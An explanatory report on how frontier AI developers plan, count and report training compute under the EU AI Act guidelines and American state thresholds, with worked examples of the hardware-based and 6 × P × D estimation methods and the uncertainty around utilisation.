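# Reporting planned and completed training compute: how frontier AI developers do it, and when

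## Training compute and why authorities ask for it early

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers use the figure to plan and budget training, and lawmakers use it to identify models that deserve close attention. Extra duties begin above 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) in the European Union, and above 10^26, ten times as many, in California, New York and Illinois. A developer that offers its model in the EU may have to report the figure during training, or even before the main run begins, when the figure is still a planned one.

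### FLOP, chips and clusters

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Training compute is the total number of these operations, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the unit manufacturers use for a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the A100, an Nvidia AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

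At peak speed, a single A100 would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand of them would need a little over five weeks. Developers therefore train large models on clusters, which are thousands of chips wired together to work on one model at once. The real time would be longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Engineers call the share of peak speed that goes into useful training operations "utilisation".

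A company also uses its chips for work other than training a particular model. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much compute the largest developers use for research, training and inference (running a finished model to answer users). The number of chips a company has is therefore not enough to work out how much compute it used to train any one model.

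The compute used in a training run depends mostly on the size of the model and the amount of data. A model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts little by little as the model processes examples. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples, as the European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Doubling both should therefore require about four times as many operations.

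### From experiments to release

Work on a new model starts with experiments, small training runs that test which methods and which mix of data work best. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast, in a remark that appears in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that a developer wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long and costly run. Together these experiments can use a great deal of compute. Epoch AI concludes in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that the final training run of GPT-5 was the smaller of the two. But it thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute overall if experiments are counted, because it puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

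Pre-training comes next. In this first large run, the model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. Developers track its progress by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the data. The run produces a raw model that is good at continuing text but not yet much of an assistant.

Post-training is all training of the same model after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning as the second stage of training and says that it teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute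 in the usual case and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning since then, so those percentages are not a reliable guide to a 2026 model.

The developer's own staff may then start to use the model, often before the public can. California has a separate reporting duty for the risks of this internal deployment. The model is then released, but training can continue. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, and treats everything the same provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, as work on the same model.

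Take an invented model whose developer plans to spend 8 × 10^25 FLOP on it, leaving experiments out of the count. Its figures might develop like this:

| Point in time | What is happening | Spent so far (10^25 FLOP) | Total the developer expects (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of experiments | The developer settles on a method and reserves a cluster | 0 | 8.0 |
| Middle of pre-training | The cluster works through the main body of data | 4.0 | 8.5 |
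| End of pre-training | A raw model exists | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| End of post-training | Reinforcement learning ran longer than planned, because it kept paying off | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Internal deployment | Staff use the model | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Release | The public gets access | 10.4 | 10.4, or more if the developer trains it further |

The developer planned to use well below 10^26 FLOP, but the final total was above that threshold. Even at the end of pre-training, when it already had a working model, the developer still expected to stay below the threshold.

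### Planned compute, completed compute and outside estimates

People use "the compute" of a model to mean three different numbers, which are easy to confuse. Planned compute is the amount the developer expects to use, stated before or during training. Completed compute is the amount the developer used, stated after training ends. An outsider's estimate is a reconstruction based on whatever information the developer has revealed.

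Most published figures for training compute are outside estimates, and their quality varies a lot. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP, with a confidence label for each. One entry, Inflection-2 at 1.0 × 10^25, comes from the developer's announcement. Epoch AI calculated 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B from the parameter count and the size of the dataset, and labels that estimate "high-precision". It calculated 2.1 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 from the training hardware and the length of the run, and labels that estimate "low-precision".

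When a developer discloses too little to calculate training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large can change whether a law seems to apply. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI gives a "speculative" estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 and a probable range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, with the three American states' threshold in the middle of that range.

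A single figure can also mix categories. Epoch AI's list gives 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 4 Behemoth, another Meta model, but notes that the model was still in training and the estimate was preliminary. This is an outsider's estimate of an unfinished run, so it is not a figure for completed compute. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a looser estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that is "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5. This estimate may turn out to be right, but an authority could not act on it.

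### Why compute, and why early

Authorities use training compute partly because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. What a model can do and how many people use it are closer to what worries authorities, but nobody can measure either that early. A developer has to estimate compute anyway, because it must reserve the chips and find the money. Heim and Koessler point out that the most advanced runs often need tens of thousands of chips, which gives a company a strong reason to get its own estimate right. The European Commission considers compute reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate. Compute is also a single number, so a developer can tell whether it is above or below a threshold. Because compute rises with cost, a threshold also keeps university groups and small firms out of the rules for the largest models.

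Compute is linked to capability through scaling laws, regularities that researchers have found across many training runs. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that the loss falls predictably as the model, the data and the compute grow. According to Kaplan, the loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But the link gets weaker at each step from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk, and Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". GPT-5, for example, came after GPT-4.5 but had a smaller final run, on Epoch AI's account. In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took less compute than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as the Chinese news agency 财联社 reported in *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流*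 (2026).

Laws use two training compute thresholds for the most advanced models, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10^23, as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26, and Mondaq reports the same number in the laws of New York and Illinois.

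GPT-4's training compute was about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, is the first model that Epoch AI estimates above 10^26 operations, at 4.6 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. Those figures cover only the final training run and assume a rental price that they admit was optimistic.

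Epoch AI finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the two thresholds amounts to less than a year and a half of growth. Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. That estimate looks high if other developers resemble Anthropic.

In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) discusses why governments would want the compute figure before training and not only at release. Until recently, he writes, a government would first learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. If governments knew the expected compute and dates in advance, public testing bodies could keep staff free for the end of the run, and security agencies could help protect the cluster against spies. Officials could also check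 the length of the run, the compute, the size of the dataset and the predicted capability against one another, since these should be consistent, and ask about any mismatch.

Belfield takes seriously the objection that planned compute is commercially sensitive, since a rival could infer costs and likely performance from it. He answers that companies can give the most sensitive details to governments without making them public. He is less worried about the paperwork, because a company about to start such a run already has the information. That seems right for the plan itself, but less obviously so if the plan changes every few weeks.

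The European Commission says a provider should estimate its total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate passes 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, the provider should keep tracking its actual and expected compute use during training and for the rest of the model's life. The reason the AI Act gives for asking so early is that developers allocate compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold.

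For the invented model in the table, this works well in the EU. A plan of 8 × 10^25 FLOP is eight times the threshold, and no ordinary change of plan would bring the total back under it. Against a threshold of 10^26, the same plan wrongly puts the model below the line until post-training is well advanced. California's law works differently, but timing matters there too, because the law applies to anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the threshold (quoted in *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, National Law Review, 2026). A developer may therefore need to know on the first day of a run, when it has only a plan to go by, whether the law covers it.

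Anyone who has to produce a compute figure, write a rule around one or judge one faces a trade-off between timeliness and certainty. An early figure is uncertain, but waiting for a certain one may mean getting it after the developer's staff have begun to use the model. How much that matters depends on how much the plan is likely to change and how close the planned compute is to the threshold.

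## Deciding which computation counts

Developers must decide which operations to count before they can add up training compute. They run experiments, generate data, abandon some runs and reuse parts of older models, and the total can be several times larger depending on how much of this work it includes. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the most detailed official rules are in Annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that counts differently takes a risk.

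Annex A.1 has two definitions of training compute. For most general-purpose models, it means the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the Commission uses a broader figure, the cumulative training compute. Under the AI Act's preamble, this covers activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods vary widely and change quickly. As a general rule, it says developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It also gives examples of what to count and what to leave out.

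An earlier draft, the Commission's AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), proposed leaving out work done before the large pre-training run, including prototypes, small test runs and hyperparameter tuning (the search for good training settings). The final version has no such cut-off, so a small early run can count if its outputs or its weights (the trained parameter values) end up in the model.

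Outside experts also advised the Commission. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, recommended counting by default everything that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models, and allowing specific exclusions under clear criteria. They acknowledged that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, because training methods were changing so quickly.

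Two other proposals differ from the Commission's. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, gave its view in a May 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want a much broader count because they expect developers to exploit any gap in the rules.

### Inside the training run

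Pre-training belongs in every version of the total. In the forward pass of each training step, the model processes some examples and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change each parameter to improve the predictions. Both passes count because they contribute directly to the parameter updates.

The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Modern chips can save time by working with shorter, less precise numbers, and without this rule a developer might count each low-precision operation as less than one. The Forum recommends the same rule because it considers the number of operations the main driver of capability.

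Recomputation is an exception. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, known as activations. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and compute them again when needed. The Commission and the Forum both exclude this extra work. The Forum explains that it only saves memory and does not make the model more capable. If recomputation counted, a developer with less memory could report a higher figure than another developer that trained an identical model.

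Casper and colleagues criticise this exclusion and others in the Forum's brief as loopholes. They would count the operations a developer's chips performed, even multiplications by zero that the final model did not strictly need. The Forum has the better argument on recomputation, because the amount depends on the developer's hardware and makes no difference to the model. However, excluding it means a developer working from chip records has to subtract the recomputation.

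Reinforcement learning needs more interpretation, because Annex A.1 has no separate entry for the model's attempts at each task. The model must make many attempts before training can strengthen what scored well, and generating them takes a great many forward passes but no backward passes. The attempts clearly contribute to the model's capabilities, and the Commission counts forward passes that generate training data, so the most natural reading is that all the attempts count, including those that scored badly.

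The scores sometimes come from a second model, called a reward model. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train such auxiliary models, but does not say whether developers should count the compute used to run them during reinforcement learning. Developers probably should count it under the general rule, since the scores shape the final model.

### Data and weights from other models

Synthetic data can take a lot of compute to produce. *RODS* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a system kept writing new exercises for a 4-billion-parameter model as the model trained. Training and data generation each ran on eight chips for 56 hours, so each took 448 chip-hours. Generation took fewer FLOP because it needed no backward pass, but it still doubled the total chip-hours.

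If synthetic data is not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the forward passes that generated it, including those for discarded samples. In its example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100, because it had to generate them all to find those 10. Without this rule, a developer that filtered its data heavily could leave out most of the compute used to generate it.

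A developer may not know how much compute went into data it bought, or even how many samples the seller discarded. The AI Office proposed in its draft to accept reasonable estimates in such cases if the developer documented its method. Casper and colleagues would also allow estimates, for example ones based on what the developer paid for the data.

The Commission exempts synthetic data that anyone can access, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. This makes less sense for data that the developer generated and then published than for text it collected from the web without knowing who or what wrote it. Read literally, the exemption would let a developer lower its total by releasing a dataset it had generated. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but only those a developer gets for free from others. They suggest that regulators might still count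 anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for instance in the previous six months.

Reused weights get stricter treatment. When a developer merges the weights of several models, or starts training from an older model's weights, the Commission says the compute behind those earlier weights should count toward the new model's total. The Forum similarly adds up the compute of separately trained models when a developer combines them and trains them further as one, but not when the models only work side by side, such as a chat model and a separate safety filter. Casper and colleagues would leave out the compute behind weights that someone else had released openly, partly because it is often impossible to trace and partly because everyone has access to those weights anyway.

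In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent" model instead of starting from its weights. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent. It gives no separate reason for this exclusion, which is hard to reconcile with its general rule because a strong parent clearly contributes to what the new model can do. The parent's outputs are synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them still counts if they are private. Training on a parent's outputs therefore adds much less to a developer's total than starting from its weights, which adds all of the parent's compute.

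Casper and colleagues would count the parent model's training compute, and they use DeepSeek-V3 to show why. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for that model. According to Casper and colleagues, much of the model's ability came from distilling a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, whose training costs the figure left out. A reported FLOP total can leave out a parent model's training in the same way.

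*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, offers another reading of the guidelines, in which the compute of the original model counts for its distilled variants. This reading conflicts with the list in Annex A.1 but fits better with another passage, where the Commission treats distillation by the same developer as a stage in the life of one model. A small variant might then fall under the rules because it belongs to a larger model, whatever its own compute total. The Commission does not explain in the guidelines how the two passages fit together.

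### Several variants of one base model

Developers often make many variants of a model from one pre-training run, and several may exceed a threshold. The Forum proposes that developers report only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. Developers could pick the best variant by benchmark scores or by their own overall judgement. The Forum argues that assessing every variant would be extremely expensive and yield little extra information.

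Reporting only the variant with the best average score is reasonable for a dozen near-identical versions. But the developer would choose the measure, and the top-scoring variant may not be the one that worries an authority most. A version with extra training in biology or hacking could easily rank second. The Forum would let developers report further variants, such as widely used ones, but would not require it.

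The Commission avoids the choice because it treats all these variants as the same model. The AI Office earlier proposed that a developer's changes to its own model should create a new model once they used more than a third of the threshold compute (about 3 × 10^24 FLOP). The final version has no such rule for a developer's own models. Casper and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could regulate developers or families of models instead of single models, but do not work out how.

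### Work that leaves nothing in the model

Much of the computing in a project does not contribute directly to the final model. The Commission does not count compute that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans". Its examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training methods, and failed experiments with synthetic data whose results the developer discards. It also excludes purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), because testing a model does not make it more capable.

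Annex A.1 does not explicitly mention failed training runs, but the same reasoning covers most of them. If a run fails and the developer starts again from scratch, it keeps only what it learned from the failure, and the compute need not count. If the developer continues from a saved copy of the failed run, the compute up to that copy counts, because the weights carry over. The Forum's rule has much the same effect, since it excludes discarded versions and branches of a model from the total.

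Selection is a harder case. Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model and a script keeps the one with the highest test score. The Forum would count one version, while Casper and colleagues would count all five. What the Commission would do is unclear. The exemption for human lessons does not obviously apply, because the script can pick the best version without any human learning anything. The argument about the 100 samples seems to apply, since the developer had to train all five versions to find the best. The developer should probably ask the Commission or count all five.

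Casper and colleagues would count experiments, abandoned branches and most evaluations, because developers train, test and retrain until they have a model they like. They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for threats to national security or training a model to refuse criminal requests, to avoid discouraging it. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a report that others can audit. The Commission instead leaves out all purely diagnostic tests but counts refusal training, because it changes the model's parameters.

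Counting only the final training run can leave out most of a developer's spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These figures include both pre-training and post-training of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

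Denain and Wu took total spending for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, from the documents the companies published when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million on such compute over a year, and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu then estimated the training FLOP of the models that each company released over a year starting one quarter later, and converted it into dollars. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and, for pre-training, a utilisation of 15 to 35%. To estimate the uncertainty, they ran 50,000 simulations with different values.

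The OpenAI share rests on weaker evidence. Epoch AI based its 2024 total of about $5 billion on press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last months of the year. It had to guess that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years. For GPT-4.5, the largest run, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. With the same price range per chip-hour, the estimated cost of that run ranges from about $130 million using all the low values to about $1.2 billion using all the high ones.

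The Chinese figures are uncertain too. A single video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and its cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5%. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside providers, so its real share may be lower. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. Using the lower range would raise the estimated cost of final runs.

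The finding that final runs are a minority of spending seems fairly reliable, at least for these companies. Their share of FLOP is probably larger. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during research, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations. Their category of other research also combines private synthetic data, which the Commission counts, with exploratory work, which it does not.

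### One project, three totals

The following hypothetical project shows how much the choice of boundary can matter. All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10. The developer trained the parent model and used it to generate the private synthetic data.

| Item | Pre-training only | EU count | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning, including sampled attempts | – | 2 | 2 |
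| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | – | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Recomputation to save memory | – | – | 1.5 |
| Experiments | – | – | 8 |
| Training of the parent model | – | – | 20 |
| **Total** | **6** | **10.5** | **40** |

Pre-training alone leaves the model well below the threshold. The EU count puts it just above, but only because it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. If the developer published that data and the Commission accepted the exemption, the total would fall to 8. The Forum's brief has no rule for synthetic data, so a developer following it could arrive at either 8 or 10.5.

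The whole-project total of 40 follows the principles of Casper and colleagues, including their exemptions. If the parent were an open model downloaded for free from another company, its 20 units would not count and the total would be 20. If 1 of the 8 units for experiments had been used for tests that only reduced risks to society, the total would be 39. The model would be above the threshold in either case.

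Training the parent model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. The new model does not automatically share the parent's status, because it had a large pre-training run of its own.

### The case for each boundary

A count of pre-training alone is the easiest to produce in advance, because pre-training is a single large run with a budget. The AI Office originally wanted only this part in the early estimate, since a developer may not yet know how much compute will follow. But as developers put more compute into post-training, the count misses a growing share of what makes models capable. It also gives developers a reason to move work from pre-training to later stages.

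The Commission's boundary follows the capabilities of the model more closely, and developers don't have to divide up research that several models share. But someone has to judge what each computation was for. An evaluation that only measures the model does not count, but if the developer later trains on the answers, the compute that produced them arguably does. The treatment of parent models is the weakest part, because a very capable model can have a small compute total.

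Counting the whole project closes most of these gaps, since moving work from one stage to another no longer changes the total. It also comes closest to measuring what a company had to invest. But developers would have to assign shared research to particular models, and Casper and colleagues accept that some of these assignments will remain unclear. They also don't say how to divide a parent model's compute among several students. If five models learned from the parent in the example, its 20 units could appear in five separate totals.

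A broader count also needs a higher threshold to cover the same models. The project in the table would total four times the EU threshold, even though its pre-training run is well below it. If lawmakers kept 10^25 and switched to a whole-project count, they would bring in many smaller models that the threshold now leaves out. Casper and colleagues take no position on where thresholds should be, but they recommend a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can reduce compute by spending more money, for example by paying human writers for data instead of generating it more cheaply with a lot of compute.

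Their most practical proposal is an itemised report. A developer that records each item separately can work out any of the three totals, and an authority can see what the developer left out. Some researchers already do this on a small scale. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives about 61,000 chip-hours for all its experiments, including about 1,000 for failed runs, pilots and calibration in the original study. It lists about 3,500 more for generating synthetic tasks. It gives only the bill, about $2,800, for closed models used through a paid service, so that part would still need an estimate in FLOP.

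## Estimating the compute of a run before it starts

Annex A.2 of the European Commission's guidelines sets out two methods a developer can use to estimate training compute before a run starts. The hardware-based approach uses the chips and how long they will run, while the architecture-based approach uses the model and how much data it will process. Developers may also use any other method that gives an accurate enough result.

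### From the chips

The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average utilisation over the whole duration.

Suppose a developer plans to pre-train a model on 30,000 chips for 80 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the 989 trillion that *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives for Nvidia's H100. The developer expects a utilisation of 40%. Eighty days are 6,912,000 seconds, so the estimate is

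30,000 × 6,912,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. With 20,000 chips for the first 20 days and 30,000 for the remaining 60 days, the total would be (1.4 + 6.2) × 10^25 = 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP. For a cluster with several types of chip, the Commission uses an average peak speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

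Utilisation is easy to misread. AI engineers usually mean "model FLOP utilisation", which they calculate by multiplying the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the chips process per second by the operations each token needs, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. Monitoring software often shows how busy the chip is instead. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a chip slowed by its memory can look busy while its model FLOP utilisation drops. If the developer entered a busy-time reading of 95%, its estimate would jump to 2.0 × 10^26.

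### From the model and its data

For large dense language models, in which every parameter works on every token, the architecture formula is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The formula 6 × P × D estimates training compute in FLOP, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a planned model with 700 billion parameters that will train on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

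The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about four. The training software calculates how the error depends on the parameter, to adjust the parameter, and how it depends on the incoming number, to pass the correction back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes a multiplication and an addition. The Commission cites *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) for the formula.

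The same reasoning applies to generating text and to fine-tuning. Generating text needs only a forward pass, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. Erben and colleagues note that if a developer freezes some parameters during fine-tuning, each of those takes 4 operations per token instead of 6, because the software doesn't need to calculate how to adjust them.

D, the number of training tokens, includes repeats. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the Commission uses about 10 trillion for D.

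The formula leaves out part of the work of attention, the mechanism that compares each token with others in the context (the text the model is processing). This work grows with the length of the context. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, including it raises the estimate by a fraction roughly equal to the context length divided by 12 times the model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token. For a width of 16,000, the increase is about 4% with a context of 8,000 tokens and about 67% with a context of 128,000.

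The Commission tries to exclude such cases in a footnote, but seems to have the condition wrong. The footnote allows the formula if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the context length, whereas Kaplan and colleagues compared the context length with the model's width. A model with a billion parameters would therefore meet the footnote's condition even with a context of a billion tokens. Developers should instead check that the width is much larger than a twelfth of the context length.

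The attention work that the simple formula omits is often small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. Only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the omitted attention work at about 2% of total pre-training compute.

The gap can be wider for small models. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts 57.9 billion operations per token for a model with 8 billion parameters and a context of 8,192 tokens. The shortcut of six times the parameter count gives 48.2 billion, or 17% less. Part of this difference comes from convention, since the paper's attention term is twice as large as the one in *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) and in Kaplan's count. The Frontier Model Forum accepts shortcuts that together change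 the total by less than 5%, so this model needs the longer formula to meet that standard. The shortcut's error alone is within the Commission's 30% limit.

Mixture-of-experts models need a different P because their layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Annex A.2 defines P as the total number of parameters, but gives the formula only for dense models. For other models it offers a more general rule, which is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Erben and colleagues recommend keeping the simple formula but counting only the parameters active for each token.

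Counting total rather than active parameters can push an estimate over a legal threshold. If only 35 billion of the planned model's 700 billion parameters were active for each token, its pre-training would take 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. Using the total would give a figure twenty times too high, which is above the threshold. The active parameters include the shared parts of the model that process every token, as well as the chosen experts. The hardware method needs no correction for inactive parameters, because unused experts perform no operations.

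### Comparing the two estimates

The two estimates for the planned run are about 1% apart. Each token takes 4.2 trillion operations, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, so a chip processes about 95 tokens per second. The whole cluster processes about 2.9 million tokens per second, or 19.7 trillion in the planned 80 days, which is almost exactly the planned amount of data.

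Agreement between the two estimates is only somewhat reassuring, because developers usually choose the length of a run to fit the data, which should make the figures match. If the developer calculated its utilisation from token speed and the 6 × P rule, a wrong parameter count (P) would also distort both estimates equally. The comparison is more useful for catching arithmetic mistakes and inconsistent plans.

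Erben and colleagues present a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, based on Epoch AI's data, in which the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4. They recommend calculating both and taking the harmonic mean, a kind of average that leans towards the lower number. Near a threshold, the choice of average can determine whether the estimate exceeds it. For estimates of 7 × 10^24 and 14 × 10^24, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, while the ordinary average is 10.5 × 10^24, above it. When the estimates differ by a factor of two, as here, a developer should look for the cause before averaging them.

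The Frontier Model Forum considers the architecture method more precise. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about the model. For a run that has not started, the architecture method seems the better starting point, since it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. Developers can then use the hardware method to check whether the plan is realistic.

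### Firm inputs and guesses

How much a developer knows depends on how close the run is. According to Erben and colleagues, it typically has only an approximate parameter count and a ceiling on available compute three to twelve months ahead. In the last two weeks, it has a final configuration and has committed the chips. For the planned run, the inputs at that point would look like this:

| Input | Planned value | How firm it is |
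|---|---|---|
| Chips (N) | 30,000 | Firm, because the developer has reserved them |
| Peak speed (H) | 10^15 FLOP per second | Firm, once the developer has chosen the numerical precision |
| Parameters (P) | 700 billion | Firm, because the design is final |
| Training tokens (D) | 20 trillion | A target the developer can change |
| Duration (L) | 80 days | A forecast that depends on speed and interruptions |
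| Utilisation (U) | 40% | A guess based on test runs |

Frequent hardware failures need not reduce utilisation much. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something fails about every half hour, according to Erben and colleagues. But they cite an estimate that failures every three hours cut utilisation by only about 1% in the training of Llama 3.

Utilisation is the least reliable input. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60% for language models, while Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35% for pre-training. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples. One example is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train, which the Commission estimates at about 10^23 FLOP, its rough threshold for general-purpose models. At 40% utilisation, the estimate would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold.

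A developer can measure utilisation in a short test, but the average over the full run may be lower. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports 21% utilisation during steady pre-training and 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included. If the planned run's 40% also excluded such slow periods, and including them lowered it by the same proportion, average utilisation would be 34% and the compute estimate would be 7.1 × 10^25.

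Software can also predict utilisation before any test. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) describes a tool that takes the model's design, the numerical precision and the number of chips, and predicts the utilisation of each feasible way of dividing up the work. The tool is meant to rank these layouts. It can rank them correctly even if its predictions are all too high or too low, so a test on the real cluster is better evidence for a compute estimate.

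The next table shows the planned run's total compute, in units of 10^25 FLOP, at different utilisation rates and durations. The chips and their peak speed stay the same.

| Duration | 20% utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 3.1 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| 80 days | 4.1 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 10.4 |
| 100 days | 5.2 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 13.0 |

All twelve totals are well above the EU threshold, so these guesses don't affect whether the developer has to notify the Commission. Three are above the American threshold of 10^26.

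The table probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because it treats duration and utilisation as independent. If the developer trains on all 20 trillion tokens, a utilisation of 30% lengthens the run to about 108 days and leaves the total at 8.4 × 10^25. If it has the cluster for only 80 days, at the same utilisation, it trains on 14.8 trillion tokens and the total falls to 6.2 × 10^25. An estimate is much more useful if the developer states whether the data or the end date is fixed.

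### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. It allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training is complete. For the planned run, the range is 5.8 × 10^25 to 1.08 × 10^26. The American laws are separate, but an error of that size could put this run over their threshold.

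The margin matters most for an estimate just under 10^25. If a developer estimates 9.5 × 10^24, the true total could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 and the estimate would still count as accurate. For any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24, the true total could exceed the threshold and still be within the margin.

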